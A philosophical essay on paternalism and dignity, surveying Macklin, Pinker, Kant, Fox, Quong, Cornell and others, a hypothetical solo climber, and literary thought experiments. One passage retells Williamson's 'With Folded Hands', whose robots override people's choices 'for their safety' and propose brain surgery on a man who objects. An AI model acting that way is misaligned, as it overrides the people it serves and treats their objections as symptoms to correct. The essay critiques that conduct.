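The American bioethicist Ruth Macklin (2003), in *Dignity is a useless concept*, argued that dignity "means no more than respect for persons or their autonomy." According to an essay in the President's Council on Bioethics' collection, she thinks that when people talk about dignity at the end of life, they mean letting patients decide about life-sustaining treatment. In other cases they mean something like confidentiality or a ban on abusive practices. Where the word has no such translation, she considers it a slogan used in place of an argument. She concluded that medical ethics could drop the concept without losing anything.

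The two court rulings fit her criticism fairly well. Most of the German court's reasoning would still hold if "autonomy" replaced "dignity" throughout. In the French case, "dignity" cannot mean autonomy, because the bans overrode Wackenheim's choice. The Council of State's finding that the shows offended dignity also does not explain what made them degrading.

The philosopher Linda Barclay replies with cases in which nobody takes away a choice. According to BioEdge, she points out that health workers often treat patients as social inferiors, and cites research that found rudeness, condescension and contempt toward the sick, homeless and poor. A nurse may get a homeless man's consent to every procedure and still sneer at him. Dignity, understood as equal rank, explains why this is wrong even though the nurse has respected his autonomy.

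Macklin could answer that sneering violates the principle of respect for persons, which she accepts. Barclay denies that respecting persons is the same as treating them with dignity. Opponents of paternalism do not need to settle this dispute if respect for persons includes respect for people's standing to decide, because they can then object to overruling people without appealing to dignity.

The psychologist Steven Pinker took up Macklin's criticism in 2008, in The New Republic's *The Stupidity of Dignity*. He was attacking the council's collection, and especially its founding chairman, Leon Kass, who had once condemned people for licking ice-cream cones in public. Pinker makes three charges:

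1. Dignity is relative, because people in different times and places disagree about what is dignified.
2. It is fungible, meaning that people trade it for other things, as patients do when they agree to a colonoscopy.
3. It can be harmful, because despots demand respect for their own dignity and impose their idea of it on everyone else.

What remains, he thinks, is people's wish for others to see them as dignified, and respecting that wish is just another application of autonomy.

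These examples are mostly about dignity of bearing. The blog post *pinker on dignity* (2008) argues that Pinker switches between senses of the word. It adds that people disagree about every moral idea, so disagreement alone doesn't show that all the answers are equally good. A patient who agrees to a colonoscopy gives up some composure, but she keeps her standing because the decision is hers. Doctors who forced one on her would violate that standing, however discreetly they did it.

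A reply in Public Discourse, an online journal, points out that people trade away autonomy too, as soldiers do when they enlist and employees do when they sign contracts, but nobody concludes that autonomy is trivial. According to Commonweal, the theologian Paul Griffiths argues that autonomy is no simpler a concept than dignity. The four meanings of autonomy that Feinberg identified support this view.

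Pinker also noticed that some of the council's contributors said slavery takes away people's dignity, while others said nothing can take it away. Both claims can be true if the first is about people's condition, which slavery degrades, and the second is about their standing, which slavery violates but doesn't destroy.

Pinker's most serious charge is that dignity can be harmful, but this applies mainly to dignity as constraint. He objects that it lets outsiders judge what other people knowingly and willingly choose, as officials did with Wackenheim. He accepts that dwarf tossing might encourage people to mistreat all dwarves, but he would want evidence before banning it. An opponent of paternalism can agree with all of this. Pinker himself relies on an idea of respect for persons similar to the one that dignity as empowerment expresses.

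### Ronald Dworkin's two principles

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) defined dignity more specifically in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He held that people should take the success of their own lives seriously, and that each person is responsible for deciding what would count as success. *Does Dignity Help in Thinking about Paternalism?* argues that this conception explains little about what is wrong with paternalism, though it seems well suited to doing so. According to the paper, the conception is too undeveloped to show when one adult's paternalism toward another is wrong on balance. It is somewhat better at explaining why some kinds of paternalism are pro tanto wrong, but it fails with others.

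Officials who force a man to attend church because they think a good life requires it are practising strong paternalism, and they take over a decision that Dworkin assigns to him. Making him wear a seat belt is weak paternalism, which leaves his idea of a successful life alone and may help him achieve it. Someone who thinks the seat-belt law wrongs him too needs a broader idea of his authority, such as Feinberg's personal sovereignty.

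Defenders of Dworkin can fairly reply that dignity could explain why paternalism is a pro tanto wrong without also settling when it is justified.

Making the conception more precise without arguing in a circle is harder. If philosophers adjusted their idea of dignity until it matched their judgments about seat belts, smoking and forced treatment, it would give those judgments no independent support. They would do better to start with cases where nobody's safety is at stake, such as when a doctor discusses a competent patient with the patient's daughter as if the patient were not in the room. If they can explain why that is disrespectful, they can ask whether a seat-belt law treats drivers in the same way.

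## The argument from dignity, premise by premise

Opponents of paternalism think officials who remove a choice to keep someone safe are rather like the doctor who talks past her patient, because they ignore that person's standing to decide. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent adult's dignity includes authority over their own life.
2. Anyone who overrides an adult's choice because they think they judge better denies that authority.
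3. Denying it wrongs the adult even if they end up better off.
4. The benefit does not cancel the wrong.
5. So removing choices for safety is objectionable even when it works.

The argument from dignity applies even if officials are right about the risk and their rule saves lives, so it does not depend on Mill's warning that interference usually goes wrong. It does not count against rules that protect other people.

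### Kant and the benevolent ruler

The claim that dignity includes authority owes a great deal to Kant, who attacked paternal government as the worst despotism. The legal philosopher Thomas Gutmann (2022) quotes the passage in *Liberalism and (how to avoid) paternalism*. Kant objected that the benevolent ruler treats his subjects as if they could not tell what is really useful or harmful to them. They must behave passively and let him judge how they ought to be happy, which suspends all their freedom and leaves them no rights.

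Kant objects that the ruler's subjects depend on his kindness for whatever they have, and that he may take it back whenever he thinks that would be better for them. This objection would apply even if the ruler were neither cruel nor mistaken and his subjects were well fed and content. Gutmann finds a similar complaint in the twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought paternalism could be despotic without being as oppressive as a brutal tyranny, because it is "an insult to my conception of myself as a human being" who is entitled to run his own life.

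The passage gives only limited support to opponents of seat-belt laws. Kant's ruler decides everything, whereas a state that requires seat belts may leave people free to marry, work, worship and vote as they like. Kant gives a reason to think adults have some authority over their own lives that a ruler's kindness cannot replace, but he doesn't show here how far that authority extends.

Gutmann argues that nearly every adult must have this authority, so the threshold of competence has to be low. He criticises a proposal by the philosopher Joel Anderson that people might need to pass a test and get a licence before making certain choices. If borrowers needed a licence to take out a large loan, for example, only good choosers would have full adult rights. Gutmann compares this to the graded privileges of a feudal society. His objection fits Waldron's idea of dignity as a high rank that everyone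 now holds, because not everyone would hold a rank that depended on passing a test.

Conly denies that autonomy is valuable enough to outweigh what people lose by choosing badly. She also thinks that those who let others ruin themselves value human beings less than they claim, and that their "respect becomes a justification for inhumanity." This is a fair criticism of a bystander who does nothing. But people who accept someone's authority to choose can still warn, argue and offer help. Conly's objection applies mainly when these have failed, and by then the dispute is about how much that authority counts, not whether people have it.

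### The brother who buys up the cigarettes

One person can deny another's authority without using force. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, the philosopher Carl Fox (2019) describes two brothers, Angus and Malcolm. Angus has decided to stop smoking, but he has failed before, and he tends to give in when he sees his favourite brand, especially in the first week. Malcolm thinks Angus will have a much better chance if he can get through that week, so first thing every morning he buys every carton of the brand from the local shops.

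Malcolm violates none of Angus's rights, since anyone may buy cigarettes, and he may be helping Angus do what Angus wants. But Fox says Malcolm treats his brother like a child, because he doesn't trust Angus to carry out his own decision and acts behind his back instead of talking to him.

If Malcolm had bought the cartons to resell them, Angus would have found the same empty shelves but would have had no reason to feel slighted. Angus would also have had no reason to feel slighted if Malcolm had suggested the plan and he had agreed. So the disrespect lies in Malcolm's reason for acting, together with his failure to ask, and not in the loss of the cigarettes.

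Seana Shiffrin, whose suggestion about paternalism Darwall took up, defines it in a way that fits this case. On her account, which Fox sets out, one person (A) acts paternalistically toward another (B) when four conditions hold:

1. A aims to affect B, or something that is B's to control.
2. A substitutes A's own judgment or action for B's.
3. The matter concerns B's own interests, or something else that is legitimately under B's control.
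4. A does this on the grounds that A's judgment or ability is in some way better than B's.

Malcolm meets all four conditions. Keeping Angus away from cigarettes was Angus's job, and Malcolm took it over because he thought he would do it better. On this account, it doesn't matter that the brothers want the same result, because choosing how to pursue a goal is also part of running one's own life.

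Shiffrin's definition of paternalism doesn't require A to act for B's good. In another of her examples, a man at a philosophy conference is asking an important question badly, so another philosopher cuts in and asks it properly. Shiffrin counts this as paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's definition excludes it if the second philosopher interrupts only because she wants to hear the answer, and Fox agrees that the word doesn't fit. But the interruption is disrespectful in much the same way as Malcolm's shopping, because she took the man's turn to speak, thinking she could do better.

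For the political philosopher Jonathan Quong, a paternalist must be trying to benefit the other person and must be acting on a negative judgment about that person's abilities. Malcolm, for example, thinks Angus lacks the willpower to look after his own interests. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, distinguishes two complaints in Quong's work. The comparative complaint is that paternalists treat themselves as having better judgment or more willpower than someone else, and so deny that the two are equals. The non-comparative complaint is that treating an adult as unable, even for a moment, to pursue their own good rationally lowers their moral status, regardless of how they compare with anyone else.

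Quong's definition also helps explain why soft paternalism seems much less offensive. In his definition, the paternalist would doubt the other person's ability even if that person had the relevant information. An officer who seizes the man on Mill's unsafe bridge thinks only that the man doesn't know it is unsafe, which could be true of anyone. If the officer keeps holding the man after telling him, it is because he doesn't trust the man to act sensibly on what he now knows.

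### Acting on a true belief about someone

Some negative judgments about people are true. Angus, for example, does give in when he sees his favourite brand. The philosopher David Enoch asks what could be wrong with believing such a judgment if the evidence supports it. He argues that nobody has a moral right to other people's good opinion, because what to believe depends on the evidence. Fox agrees, and says that someone who refuses to admit that Serena Williams is a great tennis player is mistaken but does not wrong her.

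Turner goes further, arguing that even acting on a justified negative judgment does not deny or lower anyone's moral status. Enoch, however, thinks the action can be wrong even though the belief is not. van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains Enoch's view with an example Enoch takes from Quong. A man asks a friend for a loan, and she is sure he will spend it on something bad for him, perhaps drugs. He asks her, "What's it to you what I do with this money?" Even if she is right about how he will spend it, Enoch thinks she denies the value of his autonomy if she refuses because he would be better off without the money.

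On this view, the man's autonomy gives his friend an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz illustrated the idea with Ann, a banker who must decide on an investment at the end of an exhausting day. Her tiredness is a reason not to act on her own opinion of the investment that evening, even though it is no evidence that the investment is good or bad.

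Daniel Groll applies a similar idea to medicine. A doctor might treat a patient's refusal of an operation as one more fact about what would be good for the patient, since an unwanted operation will upset him. The patient can reasonably object that his refusal was supposed to settle the matter. Likewise, Angus can admit that he has little willpower and still say that what to do about it was up to him.

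The loan is a weaker example than the cigarettes or the operation. The money belongs to the lender, who could refuse because she needs it or for no reason at all, so the man loses nothing he had a claim to. Refusing him for his own good is at most mildly disrespectful, and many people would think worse of a friend who knowingly paid for the drugs.

### A rule for everyone's weaknesses

Malcolm thinks Angus has less willpower than he does. But a legislator may vote for a seat-belt law because she thinks people in general, herself included, neglect small risks, and the law will bind her too. Conly relies on this difference, describing the errors that justify coercive laws as "a general human phenomenon, not the peculiar property of one kind of person". If everyone has the same weakness, a rule based on it treats nobody as inferior.

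This is a good answer to the comparative complaint, but not to the complaint that the rule lowers everyone's status together. At a boarding school where every pupil has to be in bed by nine, no pupil ranks below another, but the school still treats them all as children. Conly could reply that citizens of a democracy, unlike the pupils, make their own rules and can repeal them. This reply helps, but less for someone who voted against the rule. He had an equal say, but the majority still took a decision about his own safety away from him.

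Conly's reply also works only when the rule binds everyone who shares the weakness. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) argues that it is disrespectful to override only some people's control over their own good, as some well-meaning sexist policies do, even if those people benefit. An example would be a law that kept women, but not men, out of dangerous jobs.

The British ban on selling tobacco to people born from 2009 onward is an awkward case. Nobody that young could sit in Parliament in 2026, so the legislators who passed the ban gave up nothing. But they did not have to believe that people born after 2008 are more foolish than their parents, because they could defend the cutoff as a way to spare people who already smoked.

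### Cornell on what an act expresses

Shiffrin and Quong both define paternalism partly by what the paternalist thinks, and such definitions are hard to apply to laws. Some legislators may vote for a helmet law to protect riders, some to save public money, and some because helmet manufacturers donated to them. The legal scholar Nicolas Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, argues that such a law has no single intention behind it, and that the wrong lies in what the act expresses. In his view, a paternalistic act provides some benefit but also implies that the actor knows better than the person affected what is good for that person. It is objectionable when this message is insulting.

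Cornell uses two versions of a story about a marriage to show that the more forceful act is not always the more insulting. A woman loves sailing but keeps working through fine summer days, although she admits her Friday meeting hardly matters. In the first version, her husband arrives at her office one Friday, tells her he has had the meeting moved and has rented a boat, takes her briefcase and pulls her to the door over her meek protests. In the second, he urges their daughter to phone and say she misses her mother, leaves his wife's BlackBerry where she is likely to forget it, and is slow to pass on messages from work, but he never forces her to do anything.

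Cornell thinks the second husband treats her worse. In a respectful marriage, one forceful intervention implies only that she works too much, but constant steering implies that she cannot run her life. The second husband's dishonesty explains some of the difference, but Cornell points out that secrecy cannot fully explain why people dislike being steered. He doubts that people who object to a cafeteria arranging its food to encourage healthy choices would be satisfied if it put up signs explaining the arrangement.

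This theory gives another answer to the point about true beliefs. A stranger who tells a man in the street that he is overweight insults him even if the remark is true. But Cornell does not think people should take every such message as an insult. People often misjudge their own interests, so he thinks it would be arrogant of them to object to an occasional rule from a government that otherwise respects their choices.

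Cornell thinks a rule is more likely to be insulting if it singles out a group, especially one that is already disadvantaged. Critics called the American welfare reform of 1996 paternalistic because it required people to work in return for benefits, although few people object when a government encourages everybody to work. Cornell explains the complaint by saying that many people took the reform to imply that poor people, particularly black people and single mothers, were choosing not to work. He claims only that his theory makes sense of the objection, not that the reform was wrong.

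His theory has more trouble with acts that nobody notices. Suppose Malcolm pays the shopkeepers to say that the brand is out of stock, and Angus never finds out. It is hard to say what Malcolm has expressed to anyone, but Angus's complaint seems just as strong. Cornell might reply that an act can have an insulting meaning even if nobody understands it. But that meaning would come from Malcolm taking over his brother's decision, and it is simpler to say that taking over the decision was what wronged Angus.

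Fox thinks the theory also counts too many acts as paternalistic. In one of Cornell's examples, a park ranger puts up a sign forbidding climbing on some rocks to protect delicate lichens. She has not thought about the climbers, but Cornell says they could plausibly call the rule paternalistic. Fox objects that this would make any act paternalistic if someone who didn't know the reasons for it could reasonably see it that way. This seems right, since the ranger owes the climbers a clearer sign rather than an apology for overruling them. Cornell explains well why some paternalistic rules offend people more than others, but explains less well what the underlying wrong is.

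### Does it help that the paternalist cares?

Shiffrin says paternalism delivers "a special, generally impermissible, insult to autonomous agents". Fox denies that the insult is special. A burglar who steals a television also treats its owner as someone whose rights don't matter, and a philosopher who interrupts a questioner at a conference treats him as someone who need not have his turn. Fox says the burglar, the philosopher and the paternalist all fail to show recognition respect.

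The argument from dignity requires only that overriding someone's choice for their own good is disrespectful, even if the insult isn't unique to paternalism. Fox agrees that doing so calls the person's standing as an equal into question.

Fox's more important claim is that the insult is milder because paternalists act for the sake of the person they override, and so at least acknowledge that this person matters. This motive also gives them a partial excuse when they interfere wrongly, because people have a duty to help one another and cannot always wait until they are sure that someone needs help. A burglar who gives the money to the poor may also have an excuse, but his victim has no reason to feel less insulted, since the burglar was being kind to somebody else.

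People often resent interference most when it comes from those who love them, which seems to count against Fox. He says they resent it because they fear damage to the relationship. If Angus finds out about the cigarettes, he may think his brother has stopped respecting him and started pitying him.

Fox mainly discusses relations between individuals, and his argument is weaker when the paternalist is a state, because a citizen has little evidence that officials who have never met her care about her. Fox says that many states have claimed to restrict minorities for their own good while showing them very little concern, and he would call this oppression, not paternalism. Sincere kindness has a danger too, because it sets no natural limit to interference, and Kant's ruler can always find something else to improve.

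Turner thinks the distance between state and citizen can be an advantage, because a general law is less likely than a personal intervention to stigmatise anyone, provided lawmakers do not look down on the people it is meant to protect. This is a reason to prefer an impersonal rule to a hectoring official, but it does not address the objection to having the choice taken away at all.

### How someone can be wronged and better off

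The third premise implies that Malcolm has wronged Angus even if the plan works and Angus never smokes again. People accept similar judgments in other cases. For example, a woman might open her neighbour's post without permission, find an unpaid bill and pay it for him. The neighbour is better off and may be grateful, but he can still object that she had no business opening his letters.

The philosopher David Owens distinguishes wronging someone from acting wrongly, and says that "committing a wrong can be the right thing to do." In van Oosterum's example, a man breaks a promise to meet a friend because he has to help someone hit by a car. He does the right thing, but he still wrongs his friend and owes them an explanation, which he would not owe if they had never arranged to meet.

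Some benevolent interference leaves no one with a complaint. Cornell thinks the woman whose husband takes her sailing may well see it as a romantic gesture. Fox says that when a friend is feeling particularly low, it may be right to lock away his brandy and guns, with nothing to regret afterwards.

But married people often have some understanding about what they may do for each other, and despair can make a choice less voluntary. In both cases, the person may have no authority over the decision for the paternalist to deny. The third premise is plausible only when the person has that authority. Fox himself says elsewhere in the paper that even a justified intervention carries an insult.

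People who think only welfare matters will reject the premise. They will say Angus has no complaint if he is better off overall, even after counting his hurt feelings and any damage to his relationship with Malcolm. They can also explain the neighbour's objection, since everyone benefits from a rule against opening other people's post. But this explanation makes his complaint depend on what happens to everyone else's letters, when he seems to be complaining about his own.

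### Three possible conclusions

The premise that the benefit "does not cancel the wrong" could mean only that some wrong remains, or it could mean that no benefit can ever justify the interference. "Objectionable" in the conclusion is just as vague. It could mean that overriding people for their own good is always forbidden, forbidden unless the harm is grave, or merely regrettable. The difference is clearest in Arneson's example of Tom, who wants to die because someone else has adopted the rabbit he wanted, and in a ban on a dangerous sport that people love.

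| Conclusion | What it requires | Tom | The dangerous sport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forbidden | A competent adult's own good never justifies overriding them | Others must let him die | No ban |
| Forbidden unless the harm is grave | Authority usually outweighs the person's own good, but not always | Others may stop him | Usually no ban |
| Merely regrettable | Authority counts for something, but an ordinary gain in welfare can outweigh it | Others may stop him | A ban if it does more good than harm |

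The philosopher Jonathan Parry offers one way to defend an absolute prohibition. People can change what others may do to them. For example, a surgeon may operate on a patient who consents, but not on one who refuses. Parry thinks people have a similar power over whether others may use their good as a justification. Once a competent adult refuses help, others can no longer justify what they do to that person by saying it is for the person's benefit.

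Van Oosterum objects that if this is right, nobody could justify stopping Tom. Saying that rescuers would wrong Tom without acting wrongly doesn't help, because that defence relies on the good they would do him, and Tom has ruled that out as a justification. The conclusion also has the same difficulty as Feinberg's claim that personal sovereignty is absolute, which Arneson attacks.

Enoch and Groll both want to allow some paternalism, but van Oosterum argues that exclusionary reasons make this difficult. If Tom's autonomy excludes acting for his good, it does so however much is at stake. If a large enough benefit can outweigh his autonomy, then autonomy is one consideration among others and excludes nothing. Enoch and Groll could say that autonomy excludes only benefits below a certain size, but then they would have to say what that size is, and why it should let others prevent a death but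 not, for instance, excruciating pain.

The conclusion that paternalism is merely regrettable is the easiest to establish, since it requires only that some wrong remains. But it gives people very little protection. Someone who breaks a promise for a slightly better invitation, and feels a little sorry about it, has not taken the promise seriously. Similarly, if any net gain in welfare justifies overriding people, their authority protects them from little except interference that does them more harm than good, which they could object to without mentioning dignity.

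The most defensible conclusion is the middle one, that paternalism is a pro tanto wrong that usually outweighs the benefit. On this view, officials have to weigh a person's authority against the harm. Van Oosterum suggests they could do this by considering facts that strengthen or weaken the reasons for or against interfering without being reasons themselves. Tom would lose the rest of a possibly good life, which strengthens the reason to stop him, and the choice is not very significant to him, which weakens the reason to leave him alone. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood may lose just as much, but her refusal expresses her religious faith, so van Oosterum thinks her doctors might have to respect it. Cholbi, in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, also ranks paternalistic acts by how wrong they are.

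Enoch has suggested to van Oosterum that weighing the reasons may itself be disrespectful, since anyone who does it is already treating Tom's life as their business. Darwall makes a similar complaint about the parents who calculate what is best for their grown-up daughter. Van Oosterum answers, in part, that autonomy may be valuable mainly when people exercise it well. This concedes too much, because it lets the paternalist grade other people's choices, which is what Shiffrin and Quong object to. A better measure of a choice's importance would be how much it matters to the person making it, which is the measure van Oosterum uses for Tom. Officials would still weigh the reasons, but they would have to use the person's own values.

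### A solo climber

Rosa, an imaginary climber, is forty and has been climbing for twenty years. She wants to climb a remote cliff alone and without a rope. She has no dependants, nobody will be below her, and the rescue service has agreed not to come for her. She has often climbed the route with a rope, and she and the park's managers agree that she has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying without one. The managers close the route to solo climbers because they don't think the climb is worth the risk.

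Rosa is not pressured, misinformed, upset, confused or rushed. If competent adults have authority over their own lives, that authority should include deciding whether to risk their lives for something they love. If others could overrule her for the sake of her older self or the friends who would grieve for her, adults would have very little authority over any risk.

Whether the managers deny Rosa's authority depends on why they closed the route. If they had closed it to protect lichens, she would have lost the same climb without anyone overruling her judgment. But they closed it for her own good, though they know no more than she does about the rock or the odds. They disagree with her only about how much the climb is worth, so the ban corrects her ends and is therefore strong paternalism. They cannot claim a well-supported belief that she has made a mistake, because they have no evidence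 of one. Conly would not support them either, since the climb does not conflict with Rosa's own long-term ends.

The managers would have a better case if they were worried about other climbers. Suppose 30 of every 100 people who want to climb the route alone overrate their skill. The ban would then protect those 30 from a mistake, and nobody would have made a judgment about Rosa in particular. But the managers need to include Rosa in the ban only if they cannot tell the skilled climbers from the others.

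A week after the ban begins, a large block falls from the part of the cliff where Rosa would have been climbing. Without the ban she would be dead, so it has left her better off, and she may be very relieved. But the managers knew nothing about the block when they closed the route. They decided for her whether a risk to her own life was worth taking, and if that was disrespectful, the rockfall doesn't change that.

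Whether the ban was justified depends on how much Rosa's authority matters. If she could expect to live another forty years, a 1 in 100 chance of death shortens her life by about 146 days on average. If overriding people is merely regrettable, the managers may stop her unless the climb is worth roughly five months of ordinary life to her. She might sincerely say it is, and they would then have to decide whether to believe her. If overriding people is always forbidden, the managers may not stop her even if the chance of death is 99 in 100.

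On the middle view, they should let her climb when the risk is 1 in 100, because she has worked toward this for years and will probably survive. At 99 in 100, they could justify stopping her, though they would still owe her an explanation. If she were climbing only to win a small bet, they could justify stopping her at a much lower risk. A rule requiring her to wear a helmet would be easier to defend than the ban, because she could still climb.

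## Thought experiments about protection that always works

The park's managers did not know that a block was about to fall on Rosa's route. Real protectors often lack such knowledge, and some abuse their power, so it is hard to tell whether people object to protection itself or only to the mistakes and abuses. Several writers have imagined protectors who nearly always succeed, so if something still seems wrong in their stories, incompetence can't be the explanation.

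### Tocqueville's gentle despotism

In 1840 the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville, in *Democracy in America*, described a kind of despotism that he thought was new and that democracies were likely to produce. One central power keeps everybody secure, supplies what they need, arranges their pleasures, directs their industry and divides up their inheritances. It seldom forces anyone to act, and the citizens elect it. Tocqueville thought it would "degrade men without tormenting them".

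Parents have similar power over their children, but they are supposed to use it to prepare them for independence. Tocqueville's rulers would rather keep their citizens in "perpetual childhood". The citizens gain security and comfort, but they lose first the chance to make decisions and then the ability to make them, which is a loss of autonomy as a capacity.

Tocqueville thought small rules did more of this damage than large ones. People obey great commands only now and then, but they face petty ones constantly, until they stop using their own will. He leaned toward the view that, if people could have only one of the two, they need freedom in small matters more than in large ones. If Tocqueville is right, Feinberg had the priorities backwards when he advised supporters of seat-belt laws to limit personal sovereignty to the critical decisions of a life. Tocqueville's argument also implies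 that although a single seat-belt law weakens nobody's judgment, a thousand such rules might, and a legislature that weighs each rule separately would miss their combined effect.

Still, this is a prediction about what protection does to people, and a careful government might prevent the harm by leaving them enough to decide. Tocqueville himself did not expect his despotism to work for long, because people who had lost the habit of governing themselves would elect bad rulers. If we imagine that it does work, his remaining complaint is about people's standing. He thought elections made the oppression less degrading, since each citizen can imagine that he is obeying himself, but he still objected because he cared less about who gave the orders than about having to obey them. Conly replies that citizens of a democracy make their own rules, but on Tocqueville's view this only reduces the insult.

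### The Grand Inquisitor

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells his brother Alyosha a story he has made up. Christ comes back to earth in Spain during the Inquisition, and an old cardinal, the Grand Inquisitor, arrests him and explains why nobody needs him. Christ left people free to decide what is good and evil, and the Inquisitor believes most people can't bear this. He thinks they will never share bread fairly while they are free, that they long for something everyone can worship together, and that having to choose torments them. He says the church has therefore taken the burden from them and rules in Christ's name.

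The Inquisitor accuses Christ of respecting people too much to love them: "Respecting him less, Thou wouldst have asked less of him." This is a very pure form of the welfare-first position, and it resembles Conly's charge that respect can become an excuse for inhumanity.

Alyosha protests that real inquisitors just want power and money. Ivan asks him to suppose that one of them sincerely loves humanity, has starved in the desert trying to perfect himself, and has concluded that most people will never be able to use their freedom. This removes the abuse of power from the example, and Alyosha has no good answer to it. Christ answers the Inquisitor only with a kiss, and the old man lets him go but keeps his opinion.

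People under the Inquisitor gain food, peace and relief from doubt, but they lose control of their lives, since the rulers decide who may live together and who may have children. They also lose the truth, since the rulers promise a heaven they don't believe in themselves and hand out bread that the people made. The people submit gladly, but nobody can consent to an arrangement that the other side is lying about.

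The people lose standing just as clearly. The Inquisitor divides humanity into a hundred thousand who can face the truth and thousands of millions of "happy babes". Unlike Conly, he exempts the rulers from the weakness he uses to justify their rule, so the people have Quong's comparative complaint against him.

He is right that some people would gladly give up choosing. About a quarter of the participants in the lottery experiments did, but they knew what they were giving up.

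### The right to be unhappy

In *Brave New World* (1932), the English novelist Aldous Huxley imagined a World State that has abolished war, poverty and most of the miseries of old age. The state conditions people to like the lives it has planned for them and supplies a drug called soma for any remaining unhappiness. John, whom the citizens call the Savage, grew up outside this society on a reservation in New Mexico. Late in the book he argues with Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the state.

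Mond has a substitute for nearly everything the Savage misses. He agrees that living dangerously has benefits, so all citizens must take a monthly treatment that floods the body with adrenalin and has the invigorating effects of fear and rage. The Savage answers that he likes the inconveniences, and wants real danger, poetry, freedom and God. Mond tells him that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the right to have cancer, catch typhoid, go hungry and live in fear of tomorrow. After a long silence, the Savage says that he claims all of these rights.

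The Savage should have disputed the list. Someone who claims a right to refuse a vaccine doesn't want typhoid, and he could have asked for modern medicine together with the freedom to turn it down. Huxley came to a similar view, writing in a later foreword that the book's most serious defect was that the Savage must choose between an insane life in Utopia and a primitive one in a village.

The Savage also argues that empty pleasures have degraded each citizen, and Mond asks, "Degrade him from what position?" By the state's own standards a happy, hard-working consumer is perfect, and Mond says one has to stick to one set of postulates. The Savage replies, quoting Shakespeare, that a thing's dignity doesn't depend only on whether somebody prizes it. Opponents of paternalism need a similar claim, because they hold that people can have a complaint about their standing even if they feel content.

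But the Savage mostly treats dignity as a kind of excellence. He wants the citizens to be brave, chaste and self-denying, and by that standard even a man who freely chose soma would degrade himself. A ruler could appeal to this kind of dignity to take the soma away.

The citizens of the World State in Brave New World gain health, ease and youth that lasts almost until death. They lose welfare if a good life needs deep love or real achievement. They also lose autonomy, but in an unusual way, because the state rarely has to override their decisions. It shaped their wishes from the start, so that, as the Controller Mond puts it, they can't help doing what they ought to do. Since they had no earlier plans for the state to frustrate, their complaint against it is that it never let them become people who could make their own plans.

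### Machines that guard men from harm

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" appeared in the July 1947 issue of the American magazine Astounding Science Fiction. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Then the humanoids arrive, small black robots controlled by a single brain on a distant planet. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. One of them asks Underhill to sign over his business, and when he says he would rather take care of himself, it tells him that this is impossible. "It is no longer necessary for men to care for themselves," it says, because humanoids now exist to keep them safe and happy.

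On his way home Underhill is so upset that he drives straight through cross traffic. A humanoid stops him. It doesn't want to punish him, but it tells him that driving is much too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It says humanoids have sharper senses than people and never sleep or forget.

All of this is true, and Underhill has just run a light, so he can't accuse the machine of misjudging him. The ban on driving isn't purely paternalistic either, because he was endangering other people. He has a stronger complaint about losing activities that endanger nobody. The evening before, he had mended a sagging screen door and whistled while he worked. The humanoids can do every such job better, so by their standards there is no reason to let him do any of them.

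People gain safety and unlimited leisure. At first, part of what they lose is welfare, because Underhill is miserable, and to that extent the protection doesn't work. But the humanoids can fix this with brain surgery, after which he would no longer mind anything. Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands* quotes a late scene in which Underhill, shaking, insists that he is perfectly happy and adds, "You won't have to operate on me."

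The operation makes Underhill's loss of standing especially clear. His unhappiness is an objection to how the humanoids treat him, but they respond to it as a symptom and would accept nothing he said as a reason to stop. Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood, when adults on an isolated frontier tried to protect him from every hazard. Underhill is a grown man, so his protest shouldn't be dismissed as a passing mood, as a small child's often can be.

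### Nozick's experience machine

These stories depend on the reader's revulsion, which can mislead. Philosophers have more closely studied a similar reaction to the experience machine, which the American philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974. The machine can give people any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they believe the experiences are real. Nozick asked whether his readers would plug in for life, and thought they would find reasons not to.

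The case is mainly an argument about welfare. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, its target is mental statism, the view that only people's mental states affect how well their lives go. If that view were true, plugging in would be an excellent choice. Nozick thought people would refuse because they want to do things as well as have the experience of doing them, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in touch with reality. He then imagined another machine, which produces in the real world whatever results its owner would have produced. It deceives nobody, but Nozick still found it disturbing because such machines live people's lives for them. Underhill could object to the humanoids for the same reason.

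In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had spent their lives in an experience machine and could either stay or return to their real lives. He gave different students different descriptions of those real lives.

| Real life outside the machine | Would stay | Would return |
|---|---|---|
| A prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
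| A multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| No information | 46% | 54% |
| Only that it is not at all like the present life | 59% | 41% |

If people cared above all about reality, nearly everyone should have left, at least for Monaco. De Brigard suggested that many people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real, a preference psychologists call status quo bias. When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original question to students in a study published in 2014, 84 percent refused to plug in, compared with the 54 percent who chose reality when asked to suppose that their current life wasn't real. The two figures come from different groups of students, so the 30-point gap is only a rough measure of the bias.

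Weijers also designed a case with no status quo to prefer. A stranger learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and that he had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Participants split almost evenly on which life he should choose for his own good. This result is equally weak evidence for and against the claim that a machine life is bad for people.

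A wish to keep one's present life isn't always a bias. In *Experience machine experiments*, Weijers discusses the philosopher Basil Smith's suggestion that people may want to keep their relationships, which is a sensible reason to stay where they are. A student who leaves the machine loses every friend she thinks she has. Smith's experiments indicated that this explains part of De Brigard's result, though Weijers thinks some status quo bias remains. Weijers's newer surveys also suggest that relationships strongly influence people's choices. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) suggests risk aversion as another possible influence and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

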